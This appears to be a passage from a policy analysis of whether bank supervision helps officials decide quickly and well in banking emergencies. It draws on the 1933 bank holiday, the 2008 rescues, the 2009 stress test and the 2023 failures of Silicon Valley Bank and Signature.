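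Officials considering the systemic risk exception have to ask how many other banks have the same weakness as the one that failed. A recent review of that weakness across banks would give them part of the answer. They could not carry out a new one in a weekend, and the Federal Reserve itself treats urgency as a reason to examine a single bank instead. These reviews are also limited to risks that supervisors thought of in advance.

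The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Monitoring and Analysis Program Operating Manual* (2025) describes a faster procedure, called event response, for sudden shocks at the largest banks. A central group coordinates the teams at the individual banks, and those teams contact their banks at once. The group then tells senior decision-makers what has happened, how far it extends and what it may lead to. The manual's examples of such shocks include sharp market movements, wars, cyberattacks and failures at a technology supplier. In quieter times, the same group circulates a monthly summary of developments at the banks, sends the banks questions each month, and checks social media every day for signs of trouble.

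Event response is the clearest example of standing access, but the manual shows only how the procedure should work, and it applies only to the very largest banks. Tarullo notes that at the end of 2022 First Republic was the 14th largest US bank, Silicon Valley Bank the 16th and Signature the 29th. All three were too small for the most intensive form of supervision.

### Plans and records for a failed bank

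Every few years, the largest banking groups must submit a resolution plan for their own failure. The plan identifies the services other firms depend on and shows how the parts of the group rely on one another for money, staff and computer systems. Most of it is confidential, but the agencies release a public section for each group, most recently in August 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments*. In New York, one member of a bank's supervisory team was responsible for understanding its plan.

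In an emergency, officials would use the plan to find out who might buy the bank and what would stop working if nobody did. This information goes out of date slowly, because a bank's subsidiaries and computer systems change much less in a month than its deposits can in a day. But a plan can omit information officials need, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

Banks have also written recovery plans, which describe how a bank in trouble could save itself, for instance by selling a business. The OCC withdrew its standards for these plans in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026).

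When a bank fails, the FDIC must also work out how much of each customer's money is insured. This is difficult because one person may have several accounts, including joint or trust accounts, and the $250,000 limit applies separately to different kinds of ownership. An FDIC rule therefore requires banks with two million or more deposit accounts to keep records and software that can calculate each depositor's insured amount within 24 hours of a failure. Officials can then see who would lose access to money under the ordinary rule, and how much.

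The banks must be able to produce these calculations on demand, and the FDIC can test whether they can, but the banks do not send them in advance. For facts that change every day, this may prepare the government better than keeping the calculations on file, and it spares the government from holding millions of customers' records.

### From a scenario to remaining capital

For a stress test, the Federal Reserve first writes a scenario of a severe recession, with figures for such things as unemployment, property prices and interest rates over the next two years or so. Its staff then use the detailed data from the FR Y-14 to estimate how many borrowers would default, how much the bank would lose on each kind of loan, and how much it would earn in the meantime. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden fall in market prices. In simplified form, leaving out taxes and dividends, the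 calculation is:

Remaining capital = starting capital + income before losses − losses

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash, $40 billion in securities and $58 billion in loans, for total assets of $108 billion. It owes its depositors $100 billion, which leaves $8 billion in equity. Equity absorbs losses before depositors do, and it serves here as the bank's capital. The scenario is a deep recession in which commercial property prices fall. The loss rates, like the bank, are invented.

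| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on commercial property loans | 8% of $30bn | $2.4bn |
| Losses on other loans | 5% of $28bn | $1.4bn |
| Total losses | $2.4bn + $1.4bn | $3.8bn |
| Income before losses | Assumed | $1.8bn |
| Remaining capital | $8bn + $1.8bn − $3.8bn | $6.0bn |

Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. If the invented bank's risk-weighted assets stay at $60 billion, its capital ratio falls from 13.3 percent to 10 percent. The basic minimum for the highest-quality capital is 4.5 percent, so the bank is still well above it.

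The result depends on the test counting no loss on this bank's securities. Their market value is only $34 billion, because interest rates have risen since the bank bought them. The test leaves out the loss because the bank intends to hold the securities until they mature, when it will get its money back in full. That assumption is fair only if depositors leave their money in the bank long enough.

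Stress tests therefore help most when officials fear heavy loan losses and want to know which banks could absorb them, as they did in 2009. In ordinary times, the Federal Reserve uses the results of the annual test to set capital requirements for large banks. According to its summary of regulatory developments, in February 2026 it finalized the scenarios for that year's test but voted to keep the existing requirements until it had considered public comments.

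### The invented bank on a Friday night

Now suppose that depositors run on the same bank. Of its $100 billion in deposits, $70 billion is uninsured. It has $25 billion available at once, from $10 billion in cash and $15 billion that it can borrow against loans it has already pledged. On the morning of Friday, 20 November 2026, uninsured depositors start to withdraw $14 billion a day, a fifth of the original $70 billion.

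At that rate the money lasts less than two days ($25 billion ÷ $14 billion = 1.8). The bank has $11 billion left after Friday, but it needs $14 billion on Monday. It could sell its securities, which it carries at $40 billion, for $34 billion, but the $6 billion loss would cut its equity from $8 billion to $2 billion. With the proceeds it could keep paying until Thursday, when it would run out with about $11 billion of uninsured deposits still to repay. News of the loss might also make depositors leave faster.

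If the recession in the stress test also happened, the bank would lose its last $2 billion. It passed because the test did not combine the loan losses from that recession with a forced sale of securities.

Officials meeting on Friday night would have most of these numbers on file. The table assumes that the bank files the FR 2052a monthly, as a bank of this size probably would, and that its October report has arrived.

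| Figure | Amount | Source | Date of the figure | Age on Friday night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total deposits | $100bn | Call Report | 30 September | 51 days |
| Uninsured deposits | $70bn | Call Report | 30 September | 51 days |
| Book value of securities | $40bn | Call Report | 30 September | 51 days |
| Market value of securities | $34bn | Call Report | 30 September | 51 days |
| Equity | $8bn | Call Report | 30 September | 51 days |
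| Cash and ready borrowing capacity | $25bn | FR 2052a, with the lender's own records | 31 October | 20 days |
| Withdrawals on Friday | $14bn | The bank, in answer to examiners | 20 November | A few hours |

If the bank filed daily, its latest FR 2052a might be only a day or two old, but even that could predate the run. Officials who relied on the October report would think the bank still had $25 billion available when it had $11 billion.

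The age of the figures matters much less than the speed of the withdrawals. If uninsured deposits had fallen from $70 billion to $60 billion since September and a fifth of them left each day, the original $25 billion would last 2.1 days instead of 1.8, and officials would still have to act over the weekend. If only 5 percent of the $70 billion left each day, the money would last seven days, and the bank might have time to find a buyer or raise capital. On Friday night, officials could not learn from any regular report which of these situations they faced, so they would have to ask the bank, and they would need a reason to believe its answer.

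## How did earlier bank emergencies go with and without that information?

If files and examiners make fast decisions possible, officials should have decided faster or better about firms they knew well than about firms they hardly knew. The crises of 1933 and 2008–09 allow a rough check because the government had to deal with both kinds of firm, sometimes in the same week.

### Sorting the banks in March 1933

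By early March 1933, depositors had been pulling cash out of American banks for a month. The new president, Franklin Roosevelt, closed every bank in the country from Monday, 6 March, and officials then had about a week to choose which ones could reopen. Francis Awalt, the acting head of the OCC, which supervised national banks, was responsible for much of that work.

Awalt (1969) recalled in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, a memoir written 25 years after the events, that the office had "reasonably accurate information" on all 5,938 national banks. Federal examiners visited most of them twice a year, although the crisis had changed many banks since the last visit. The office had no firm knowledge of state-supervised banks, especially those outside the Federal Reserve System.

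Officials divided the banks into three classes. Class A banks had enough liquid assets to meet every demand at once. Class B banks needed support, such as new capital, and Class C banks would stay closed unless someone reorganized them. In the early hours of 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners to ask for a list of all their banks, sorted into groups, by wire by 6 p.m. The lists came in during the day. A lawyer then spent the night sticking colored pins into a map to check that no region would be without open banks.

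On 9 March, Awalt told a Senate committee that about 2,600 national banks could reopen under existing law, and about 5,300 could if Congress passed the emergency bill. On 4 March, before the examiners had sent their lists, he had guessed that 2,200 could reopen under existing law, which was about 15 percent too low.

Nobody could have examined nearly 6,000 banks in a day. The examiners could sort them only because they had visited them before, and this is the clearest case on record of earlier supervision making an emergency decision fast. That same week, however, federal officials handed the state banks outside the Federal Reserve System back to the states. Awalt explained that federal officials knew too little about these banks to deal with them in the time available. Many of those involved thought the handover was a mistake.

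Officials with good examination records still disagreed about hard cases. In July 1932 an examiner had warned that Bank of America, which had more than $600 million in liabilities to depositors, would be in jeopardy unless its management and the economy changed. A newer examination did not show it to be insolvent. Awalt wanted to let it reopen, partly because he thought keeping it shut would be disastrous for the economy from Chicago westward. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco refused at 6 p.m. to recommend this but gave way at about 2 a.m.

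### Did the sorting matter?

The reopening went far better than officials had feared. In the four weeks to 8 March, the public's cash holdings had risen $1.78 billion, and by the end of the month people had put two-thirds of that back in the banks. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index rose 15 percent.

In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, the economist Silber (2009) gives most of the credit for that success to a government guarantee. The emergency law let the Federal Reserve lend newly printed currency against almost any sound asset a bank held, and Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover the Federal Reserve's losses on these loans. In effect, the government guaranteed every deposit in every bank it allowed to open. Newspapers reported this at the time, so at least some depositors knew it. Silber also quotes the historian Barrie Wigmore, who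 thought officials reviewed the banks too hastily to inspire much confidence, since they lacked current information and standards for judging which banks should open.

*The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2021) gives examiners a larger role, arguing that people believed Roosevelt's assurance about the reopened banks because supervisors kept others closed. On 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still shut.

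The two explanations are compatible. A government that guarantees every reopened bank has a strong reason to keep the worst ones closed, and the directors of the New York Fed asked for a veto over reopenings because they expected to carry most of the burden. But a full guarantee also hides mistakes, since depositors have no reason to run even from a weak bank. The calm that followed therefore shows that the policy worked, but it is weak evidence of how accurately the examiners had sorted the banks. When Roosevelt read out a draft of the radio address promising that only sound banks would open, Awalt warned that there might be some exceptions.

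Other parts of the 1933 crisis went badly even though officials were well informed, because of two obstacles that more information about banks would not have removed. In February a team examined the assets of two large Detroit banking groups, and its leader worked out a rescue for one of them, calculated to the cent. The plan collapsed because Henry Ford refused to let a new government loan be repaid before $7.5 million of Ford deposits. Michigan's governor closed the state's banks that night, and the panic spread to the rest of the country. Then, on 2 and 3 March, the outgoing and incoming administrations could not agree on who would take responsibility for closing banks nationwide, which President Hoover's attorney general thought the law barely allowed.

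Officials also saved time because, months earlier, Awalt and a Federal Reserve lawyer had drafted two parts of what became the emergency law. Awalt had kept the drafts locked up at the office. A government can prepare in this way without knowing anything about a particular bank.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

In 2008 the Federal Reserve had to make emergency decisions about three large firms that it had not traditionally supervised. The first was Bear Stearns, an investment bank that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw through a program it ran. In *Bear Stearns*, Ryback found little serious, coordinated supervision of the bank's parent company.

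In the week of 10 March 2008, rumors spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and other firms stopped lending to it even against collateral, according to the inspector general's review of the SEC program that supervised it (SEC (2008)). On the evening of Thursday, 13 March, Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, joined a conference call with the SEC and the Federal Reserve Board, as he described in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (Geithner (2008)). Officials decided overnight to rescue a firm that another agency supervised, and on Friday the New York Fed was funding it through JPMorgan Chase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns*, the Federal Reserve had never before committed itself to bailing out a firm that was not a commercial bank.

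JPMorgan then bought Bear Stearns with federal help. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, later judged that the deal had averted catastrophe, but only "for the time being" (FCIC's *March to August 2008*). The deal led some investors and lenders to expect the government to help the next large firm too.

The Federal Reserve knew more about Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, by the time it failed. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the Federal Reserve began lending directly to investment banks, and Lehman borrowed from the new facility within two weeks. A senior SEC official told the FCIC that this lending had made the Federal Reserve "the de facto primary regulator" of these firms. At first the Federal Reserve pressed them mainly to raise capital, and it and the SEC only gradually recognized the importance of liquidity. The Federal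 Reserve therefore had six months of access to Lehman and a strong reason to use it. Officials still found no way to save the firm over the weekend of 13 September, and it filed for bankruptcy on the Monday.

On Tuesday the New York Fed provided an $85 billion credit facility to American International Group (AIG), an insurance conglomerate, and took a stake of about 80 percent in return. AIG was supervised by state insurance regulators and the Office of Thrift Supervision, not by the Federal Reserve. Within two days, then, officials let one firm fail and rescued another that they knew less well.

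Both decisions soon looked bad. SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), a report by the inspector general for the 2008 bank rescue program, notes that many market observers thought Lehman's failure was especially harmful because it showed that the government might not rescue large firms. AIG needed far more than $85 billion, and by the following spring the government had committed more than twice that amount.

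Information may have had little to do with why the Federal Reserve rescued AIG but not Lehman. Fed officials have long said that the law required good collateral for an emergency loan, and that AIG had enough and Lehman did not. Critics dispute this, but if the officials are right, the Fed could not have lent to Lehman even with complete information about it.

### Wachovia

Wachovia was the fourth-largest US banking organization, with just over $800 billion in assets, and supervisors had watched it weaken for months. According to the FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis*, the FDIC lowered its internal outlook rating for the bank in early 2008 because of falling asset values, mortgage-related holdings that were hard to sell, and rising provisions for bad loans. In August the OCC, which had been monitoring Wachovia closely, cut the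 bank's overall CAMELS rating to 3.

Officials were less sure about Wachovia's cash. On 11 September Wachovia asked for an exemption from a rule that restricts transactions between a bank and the rest of its group, because its parent company needed money. The Federal Reserve refused because its officials believed Wachovia had plenty of cash. Lehman then failed, depositors left Wachovia faster, and the Federal Reserve granted the exemption on 19 September.

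A week later Wachovia suffered a run. On Friday, 26 September, the day after Washington Mutual failed, depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion. This was only 1.4 percent of Wachovia's domestic deposits, but other lenders were pulling back too. By the end of the day Wachovia had told the OCC it could not pay what it would owe on Monday morning. By Monday officials had approved the first systemic risk exception.

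They approved it so that another bank could buy Wachovia with the FDIC sharing the losses. Wells Fargo had considered buying it without help but changed its mind on Sunday morning, which left two assisted bids:

- **Wells Fargo:** The FDIC estimated that this bid would cost its insurance fund between $5.6 billion and $7.2 billion.
- **Citigroup:** This bid covered a much larger pool of assets, up to $312 billion, but Citigroup would bear the first $42 billion of losses. The FDIC expected to pay nothing even in the most severe scenario.

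The FDIC chose Citigroup's bid for Wachovia. Officials probably could not have compared the two bids in a weekend without already knowing about Wachovia's loans, so supervision may have improved the terms of the rescue even if it did not affect the decision to rescue the bank.

On Thursday Wells Fargo came back with a higher price and no request for assistance, and it completed the purchase. Three days earlier, officials had acted on the belief that no buyer would come forward without federal help. That belief may still have been correct on Sunday, because on Tuesday the Internal Revenue Service greatly eased the rules for writing off an acquired bank's losses, which made Wachovia more valuable to a buyer. American Banker's *FCIC Challenges Official View of Wachovia's Downfall, Aftermath* reports that members of the FCIC later asked about that intervention, and also why regulators had let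 Wachovia grow so fast without adequate capital and liquidity.

### Citigroup

Citigroup, the buyer the FDIC had chosen, needed its own rescue eight weeks later. This is the hardest case for the view that supervision prepares officials to decide well, because few firms had more supervisors, and the New York Fed's examiners then still did most of their work on site. In May 2008 the New York Fed made Citigroup draw up a plan to monitor its risks better, and in June the OCC required it to improve its risk management, HuffPost reported.

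On 14 October 2008, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC still publicly described Citigroup and eight other firms as healthy when they announced that all nine would receive government capital. They were trying to calm the markets, so they may have privately thought otherwise. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion that year.

The decision took less than four days. Geithner and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, held a conference call with the heads of the other agencies on the morning of Thursday, 20 November. That night the balances in the unit that handled payments for companies and governments fell by $13.8 billion, to $274.2 billion. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception on Sunday, and the government announced a package that included $20 billion in new capital and guarantees on a pool of about $306 billion in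 assets.

Throughout the weekend, supervisors at the OCC gave officials some of the data and analysis they needed. Both the OCC and Citigroup projected that the main bank would be unable to meet withdrawals in the coming week without help, so officials could be fairly confident that Citigroup was about to fail.

They also had to find that its failure would seriously harm the economy, and their evidence for this was much weaker. SIGTARP called the process "strikingly ad hoc" and concluded that the consensus seemed to rest on "gut instinct and fear of the unknown" as much as on objective criteria. Its interviews support that conclusion. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said it was "not even a close call". Paulson had said that if Citigroup was not systemic, he did not know what was. The New York Fed had told Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, that a failure would cause trouble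 in global markets, but she recalled, "We didn't have our own information to verify this statement." One FDIC director voted in favor but complained of "selective creativity" in deciding which firms counted as systemic.

The paperwork also came late. The Federal Reserve's letter and memorandum explaining why Citigroup mattered are dated 2 and 3 December, more than a week after the vote, and Paulson signed the written determination on 15 January 2009. Staff may have made the same points aloud during the weekend. The memorandum and letter consist largely of figures that any supervisor could have looked up in September, such as $2 trillion in assets, $175.4 billion in uninsured domestic deposits and derivatives with a face value of more than $35 trillion. They show that Citigroup was enormous and connected to nearly everyone, but nobody had produced a study that officials could use to judge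 how much damage its failure would cause.

Officials from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC testified to the FCIC that their agencies could oversee the soundness of individual banks but lacked the legal authority to check them for systemic risk, according to the Associated Press. So after years of supervision, regulators had a lot of information about Citigroup but much less about how its collapse would affect everyone else.

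In explaining their view of Citigroup, the officials themselves pointed to Lehman's failure ten weeks earlier. Bernanke expected the damage from Citigroup to be "Lehman times two or three". The market's behavior toward Citigroup alarmed an official at the New York Fed because the same thing had happened just before Lehman failed. A defender of supervision could reply that years of reading about Citigroup may also have made the decision easy for Bernanke, because what looks like instinct is often knowledge so familiar that people no longer cite it.

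SIGTARP found no evidence that the decision was wrong. Citigroup's share price stabilized and its borrowing became easier as soon as the government announced the package, and the government eventually made a profit of more than $12 billion. The profit shows that the investment paid off, but not that Citigroup's failure would have brought down other firms. The package also didn't solve Citigroup's problems, and within months the government had to restructure its investment and became the largest common shareholder. SIGTARP thought the rescue encouraged large firms to take more risk, and GAO raised the same concern in its 2010 review of how regulators had used the exception.

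SIGTARP wanted officials to write objective criteria for systemic risk before the next crisis, so that their decisions would be less arbitrary. Geithner told the inspector general that purely objective criteria would not work, because officials cannot judge what is systemic until they know what kind of shock they face, and because firms would adapt to any published criteria. SIGTARP answered that even imperfect criteria would help officials deciding under extreme pressure. If Geithner was right, officials cannot fully prepare for these decisions, however much data they collect about each bank.

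### The 2009 stress test

In February 2009 officials turned from single firms to testing which of the 19 largest US bank holding companies could survive a worse recession. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies described the test on 25 February and published each company's results on 7 May, ten weeks later. They estimated that the 19 companies could lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher of two scenarios, and told ten of them, including Citigroup, to add a total of about $75 billion in capital.

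Supervisors already followed most of these companies closely, but an examiner who knew one bank's loans thoroughly could not have said how they would perform compared with those at 18 others. Each company kept records in its own way, and the FR Y-14, the detailed report that now supplies data for the stress tests, did not yet exist. The companies therefore had to put their loans, securities and expected losses into common templates. Supervisors then questioned the estimates and compared them across companies.

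The review could also take ten weeks because no company had to be saved by Monday morning. The Treasury had promised capital to any that could not raise enough from investors. Confidence in the banks improved after the results came out, but as in 1933, the promise of support could have produced much of the improvement, regardless of how accurate the estimates were.

Awalt's examiners had sorted thousands of banks in a day, but only by the cruder test of whether each could open and pay its depositors immediately. An examiner who had visited a bank within the past six months could make a reasonable guess about that. Officials who had to forecast two years of losses on the same basis for every company needed data that nobody had yet assembled.

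### Speed, accuracy, both or neither?

| Case | Information held beforehand | Time taken | Decision | How it looked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National banks, 1933 | Examinations about twice a year | One day for the examiners' lists; about a week to the first reopenings | Reopen, support or keep closed | Successful, but a guarantee hid any errors |
| State banks outside the Federal Reserve System, 1933 | Almost none at federal level | No federal decision | Left to the states | Many officials thought it a mistake |
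| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | Little at the Federal Reserve; the SEC was the supervisor | Overnight for the first loan | Rescue | Averted a collapse for a time; set a precedent |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | About six months of access | A weekend | No rescue | Widely seen as very damaging |
| AIG, September 2008 | No Federal Reserve supervision | A few days at most | Rescue | The first sum was far too small |
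| Wachovia, September 2008 | Long supervision; two recent downgrades | Three days | Assisted sale to Citigroup | A buyer soon appeared that needed no assistance |
| Citigroup, November 2008 | Long and intensive supervision | Less than four days | Rescue | No evidence of error; more restructuring needed |
| 19 companies, 2009 | Long supervision of most, but no comparable data | Ten weeks | Ten told to add capital | Confidence improved, with a government promise behind it |

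In 2008, officials took about as long to decide about Citigroup, which they knew very well, as about AIG, which the Federal Reserve did not supervise. In each case they finished when the firm was about to run out of money, so prior information does not explain how fast they decided about single firms. It does seem to explain the speed of the 1933 sorting, when officials had to rank thousands of banks and gave up on the group they knew nothing about. The 2009 test fits the same pattern, since it was slow and officials lacked comparable data.

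The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Supervisors correctly predicted trouble at Wachovia, and they could tell officials within hours that Wachovia and Citigroup would be unable to pay. Similarly, in March 2023, officials learned from existing contacts which other banks were suffering runs. But no case shows that long supervision made officials better at predicting how far a failure would spread. These cases suggest that prior information explains neither the speed nor the quality of officials' finding that a single firm's failure would be systemic.

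Eight cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. Five are from the same year and involve many of the same people, who were learning from each failure. The law, the available buyers and market conditions also changed from case to case. The firms with the most supervisors tend to be the largest, so officials might have judged Citigroup systemic just as quickly from its size alone.

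## How accurate and how current is what supervisors know?

Examiners had supervised Silicon Valley Bank and Signature for years, yet both failed with almost no warning, which casts doubt on the idea that supervision prepares a government for emergencies. When depositors ran on Signature on Friday, 10 March 2023, its overall rating was still "satisfactory". The FDIC cut the rating to the worst possible score the next day, and New York closed the bank the day after that.

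Officials who reviewed these failures mostly asked why supervisors had not prevented them, rather than whether supervisors' knowledge was useful once the banks were failing. The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank does not address the second question because it covers events only up to 8 March. But the reviews do describe what supervisors had on file and when.

### Ratings and findings

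GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) gives both banks' CAMELS ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Rating | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 11 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, overall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Closed |
| Silicon Valley Bank, management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Closed |
| Silicon Valley Bank, liquidity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Closed |
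| Signature, overall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unfinished | 5 |
| Signature, management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unfinished | 5 |
| Signature, liquidity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Unfinished | 5 |

The examiners' written findings were much less reassuring than these scores. In 2018 they noted that Silicon Valley Bank's funding was concentrated and could become volatile at short notice, yet they gave it the top rating for liquidity that year and for the next three. In 2020 they noted that the bank's own stress tests gave no information about cash shortages lasting 30 days or less. The run in 2023 took two days. By then the bank had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve.

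The FDIC had also warned Signature, telling its board in 2019 to improve the bank's plan for a cash shortage. The matter was still open when the bank failed. Examiners gave Signature's managers a paper on the danger of uninsured deposits that used the 2008 failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac as examples. The managers replied that their client relationships were much stronger. The bank's president was still dismissing the examiners' concerns at noon on 10 March, and the run started that afternoon.

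Officials can use ratings to sort banks quickly in an emergency, but here the ratings would have misled them. On 9 March, a list of banks sorted by overall rating would have shown Silicon Valley Bank at a middling 3 and Signature among the sound banks. A list sorted by uninsured deposits would have put both near the top. Other banks' ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms either list would have produced.

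### Not knowing and not acting

Supervisors missed some important facts. They did not treat interest rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank as material until late 2022. Tarullo, citing the Federal Reserve's inspector general, suggests that they were reassured by the bank's purchases of safe government securities and overlooked how much value these would lose once rates rose. One of their standard measures also made the bank's deposits look stable, because it counted large uninsured business accounts as "core" funding. Tarullo found no evidence that supervisors realized depositors from a single industry might all need their money at once.

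Other warnings inside the Federal Reserve led to no action. Staff in Washington used a model that indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but the public record shows no follow-up. In July 2022 the bank failed its own liquidity stress test. Its managers called the shortfall "operational", and supervisors accepted this. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. The bank also switched to less conservative assumptions in its tests.

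In many cases, though, supervisors knew about a problem and were slow to act on it. They reviewed Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity management in August 2021 and sent the bank six findings that November. In May 2022 they gave it seven more months to deal with one of the findings. They lowered its ratings that summer (GAO dates this to 30 June, the Federal Reserve to August) and began drafting an informal enforcement agreement. The draft that the Federal Reserve cites is dated 10 March 2023, the day California closed the bank.

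Supervisors were slow for several reasons. Scheduled supervision hours for Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Staff in San Francisco usually sought agreement from Washington before changing a rating. They told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticizing one. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

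At the FDIC, the main problem was a shortage of staff. From 2020 on, an average of 40 percent of the large-bank examiner posts in its New York office were vacant or filled by temporary staff. Examiners are generally supposed to send a bank a letter with their findings within 50 to 60 days of discussing them with the bank. According to the House Financial Services Committee (2023), 24 of 36 such letters to Signature took 100 days or more.

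Failing to act on a weakness does less damage to a later emergency decision than failing to notice it. If supervisors identify a weakness and do too little about it, the bank is more likely to fail, but the finding is still in the file and the examiners still remember it. GAO concluded that regulators had identified the liquidity and management risks at both banks but had not escalated their response in time. With the important exception of interest rates, the record is therefore stronger evidence against supervision as a way to prevent failures than as a way to prepare for them.

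Delay also leaves the information out of date. The FDIC had been considering lower ratings for Signature and expected to act in the second quarter of 2023. Until 11 March, anyone in Washington who relied on the official rating would have been reading the examiners' opinion from an earlier year.

### How quickly the information ages

When Silicon Valley Bank became large enough for closer supervision in 2021, the Federal Reserve replaced its supervisory team of about eight people with a new team of 20. The new team started from an assessment issued that May, based on examination work from the previous autumn. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, so part of this assessment described a much smaller bank.

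The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank's earlier ratings had also made downgrades harder in practice, because they had established a view of it as a solid firm. In November 2021, after finding serious weaknesses in how the bank managed its liquidity, staff questioned whether they could reasonably change a rating that was only four months old.

Some kinds of information stay accurate much longer than others. Signature had $29.8 billion in cash at the end of 2021 and $6.1 billion a year later, so an official using the older figure would have been wrong by a factor of almost five. By contrast, the 2019 finding about its planning was still accurate more than three years later, on 10 March 2023, when Signature's managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow. They approached the Federal Home Loan Bank, one of their lenders, too late in the day and had not pledged enough collateral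 to the Federal Reserve.

In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have the right arrangements in place when it needed them. The Federal Reserve thinks that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

In both cases the examiners' opinion of the managers stayed useful for longer than the bank's figures. But these are only two banks, and both had been slow to correct their problems. If a bank fixes its plan a month after an examination, the old finding is no longer correct and may lead officials to distrust the bank unfairly.

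### Can supervisors tell which banks will fail?

Weak banks are easier to identify than the case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests. *Bank Failures: The Roles of Solvency and Liquidity* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) compares 2,887 US banks that failed with banks that survived. Even five years before failing, the banks that failed had on average less capital, more bad loans and more expensive funding. *Failing Banks* (2025), by the same economists, uses balance sheets and economic conditions to estimate each bank's chance of failing, then adds up the estimates to predict the industry's failure rate. These predictions account for 40 percent of the variation in the actual rate, which is a lot for something often described as unpredictable.

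It is much harder to predict when a weak bank will fail. Many banks with a high estimated risk stay open for some time, which the economists take as a sign that depositors are slow to react. They also argue that banks that failed in runs were usually already insolvent. Before the FDIC existed, banks lost an average of 13 percent of their deposits immediately before failing, while Silicon Valley Bank lost nearly a quarter of its deposits in a day.

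Supervisors seem to be good at predicting bank failures. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) reported in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors "anticipate most bank failures with a high degree of accuracy". The New York Fed lists the paper as revised in July 2026, and the reworded abstract omits that sentence. Correia and colleagues now emphasize that most failures happen because supervisors decide to close a bank, and that they base this decision on its book equity (the equity shown in its accounts).

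Supervisors' predictions of bank failure may be less impressive than their accuracy suggests, because a supervisor who also decides when to close a bank is partly predicting their own decision. Supervisors influence the accounts too, because they make troubled banks recognize losses. To measure this influence, economists used differences in supervisors' strictness during the 2007–09 crisis that did not arise from the condition of the banks. Stricter supervisors made banks recognize more losses and closed them sooner and more often. This saved the FDIC money but could also reduce lending.

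The accounts of the two banks that failed in March 2023 looked healthy, so these banks do not fit this pattern. The FDIC's inspector general reports that Signature counted as well capitalized under the law that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls (FDIC OIG, 2023). Silicon Valley Bank reported about $15 billion in equity at the end of 2022. Tarullo cites the economist Andrew Metrick's calculation that its equity was minus $3 billion at market prices.

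Supervisors who rely on book equity will therefore know least when depositors suddenly worry about losses that the accounts leave out, which is also when officials may have only a weekend to decide. In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider warning signs other than capital as triggers for early action. The regulators considered the idea but did not add any new triggers.

Broader studies are more favorable to supervision. Tarullo reviewed them and found that the results vary, partly because researchers asked different questions, but that overall they suggest supervision has made banks safer. One of the studies, by Kandrac and Schlusche, is a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers determined which banks got less supervision. It found that on-site examination made supervision more effective.

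Many of the researchers in this field work for the banking agencies, since few others can see confidential ratings. None of this work directly shows whether examinations help officials make better decisions in an emergency. If examinations reduce risk on average, officials will face fewer emergencies, but they may not decide any better when one comes.

### Do examiners come to share the bank's view?

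Capture is the tendency of officials to adopt the interests or views of the firms they oversee. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank one day may avoid offending it. An examiner who spends years with the same bankers may come to accept their explanations or prefer to avoid arguments.

The record of Silicon Valley Bank gives this theory some support. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of its liquidity shortfall and generally agreed that its plans for correcting problems were reasonable. But they may have done so because they were inexperienced or expected no support from their superiors, and the Federal Reserve found no evidence of unethical behavior. Signature fits the theory poorly, because the FDIC was too lenient even though its examiners kept their independence. They argued with the bank's managers about uninsured deposits and repeated their recommendations when they found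 that the bank had not fixed problems it claimed to have fixed.

Tarullo doubts that capture explains much in general. Banks presumably want to hire examiners who are good at finding problems, so being lenient is unlikely to help an examiner get hired. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi concluded in a 2014 study, which Tarullo cites, that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement increases, not as a reward for favors.

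Tarullo puts more weight on pressures inside the agencies. Leaders cannot watch hundreds of examiners, so they issue lists of priorities. Working through the list is safe for an examiner, but spending weeks on an unlisted concern risks a rebuff, and a bank that hears of the rebuff may stop listening to that examiner. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and most said that a bank failure was a remote possibility, while ignoring their leaders' priorities had immediate consequences. Tarullo admits this evidence is anecdotal, but such pressures would explain how sincere and competent examiners could miss a new kind of risk.

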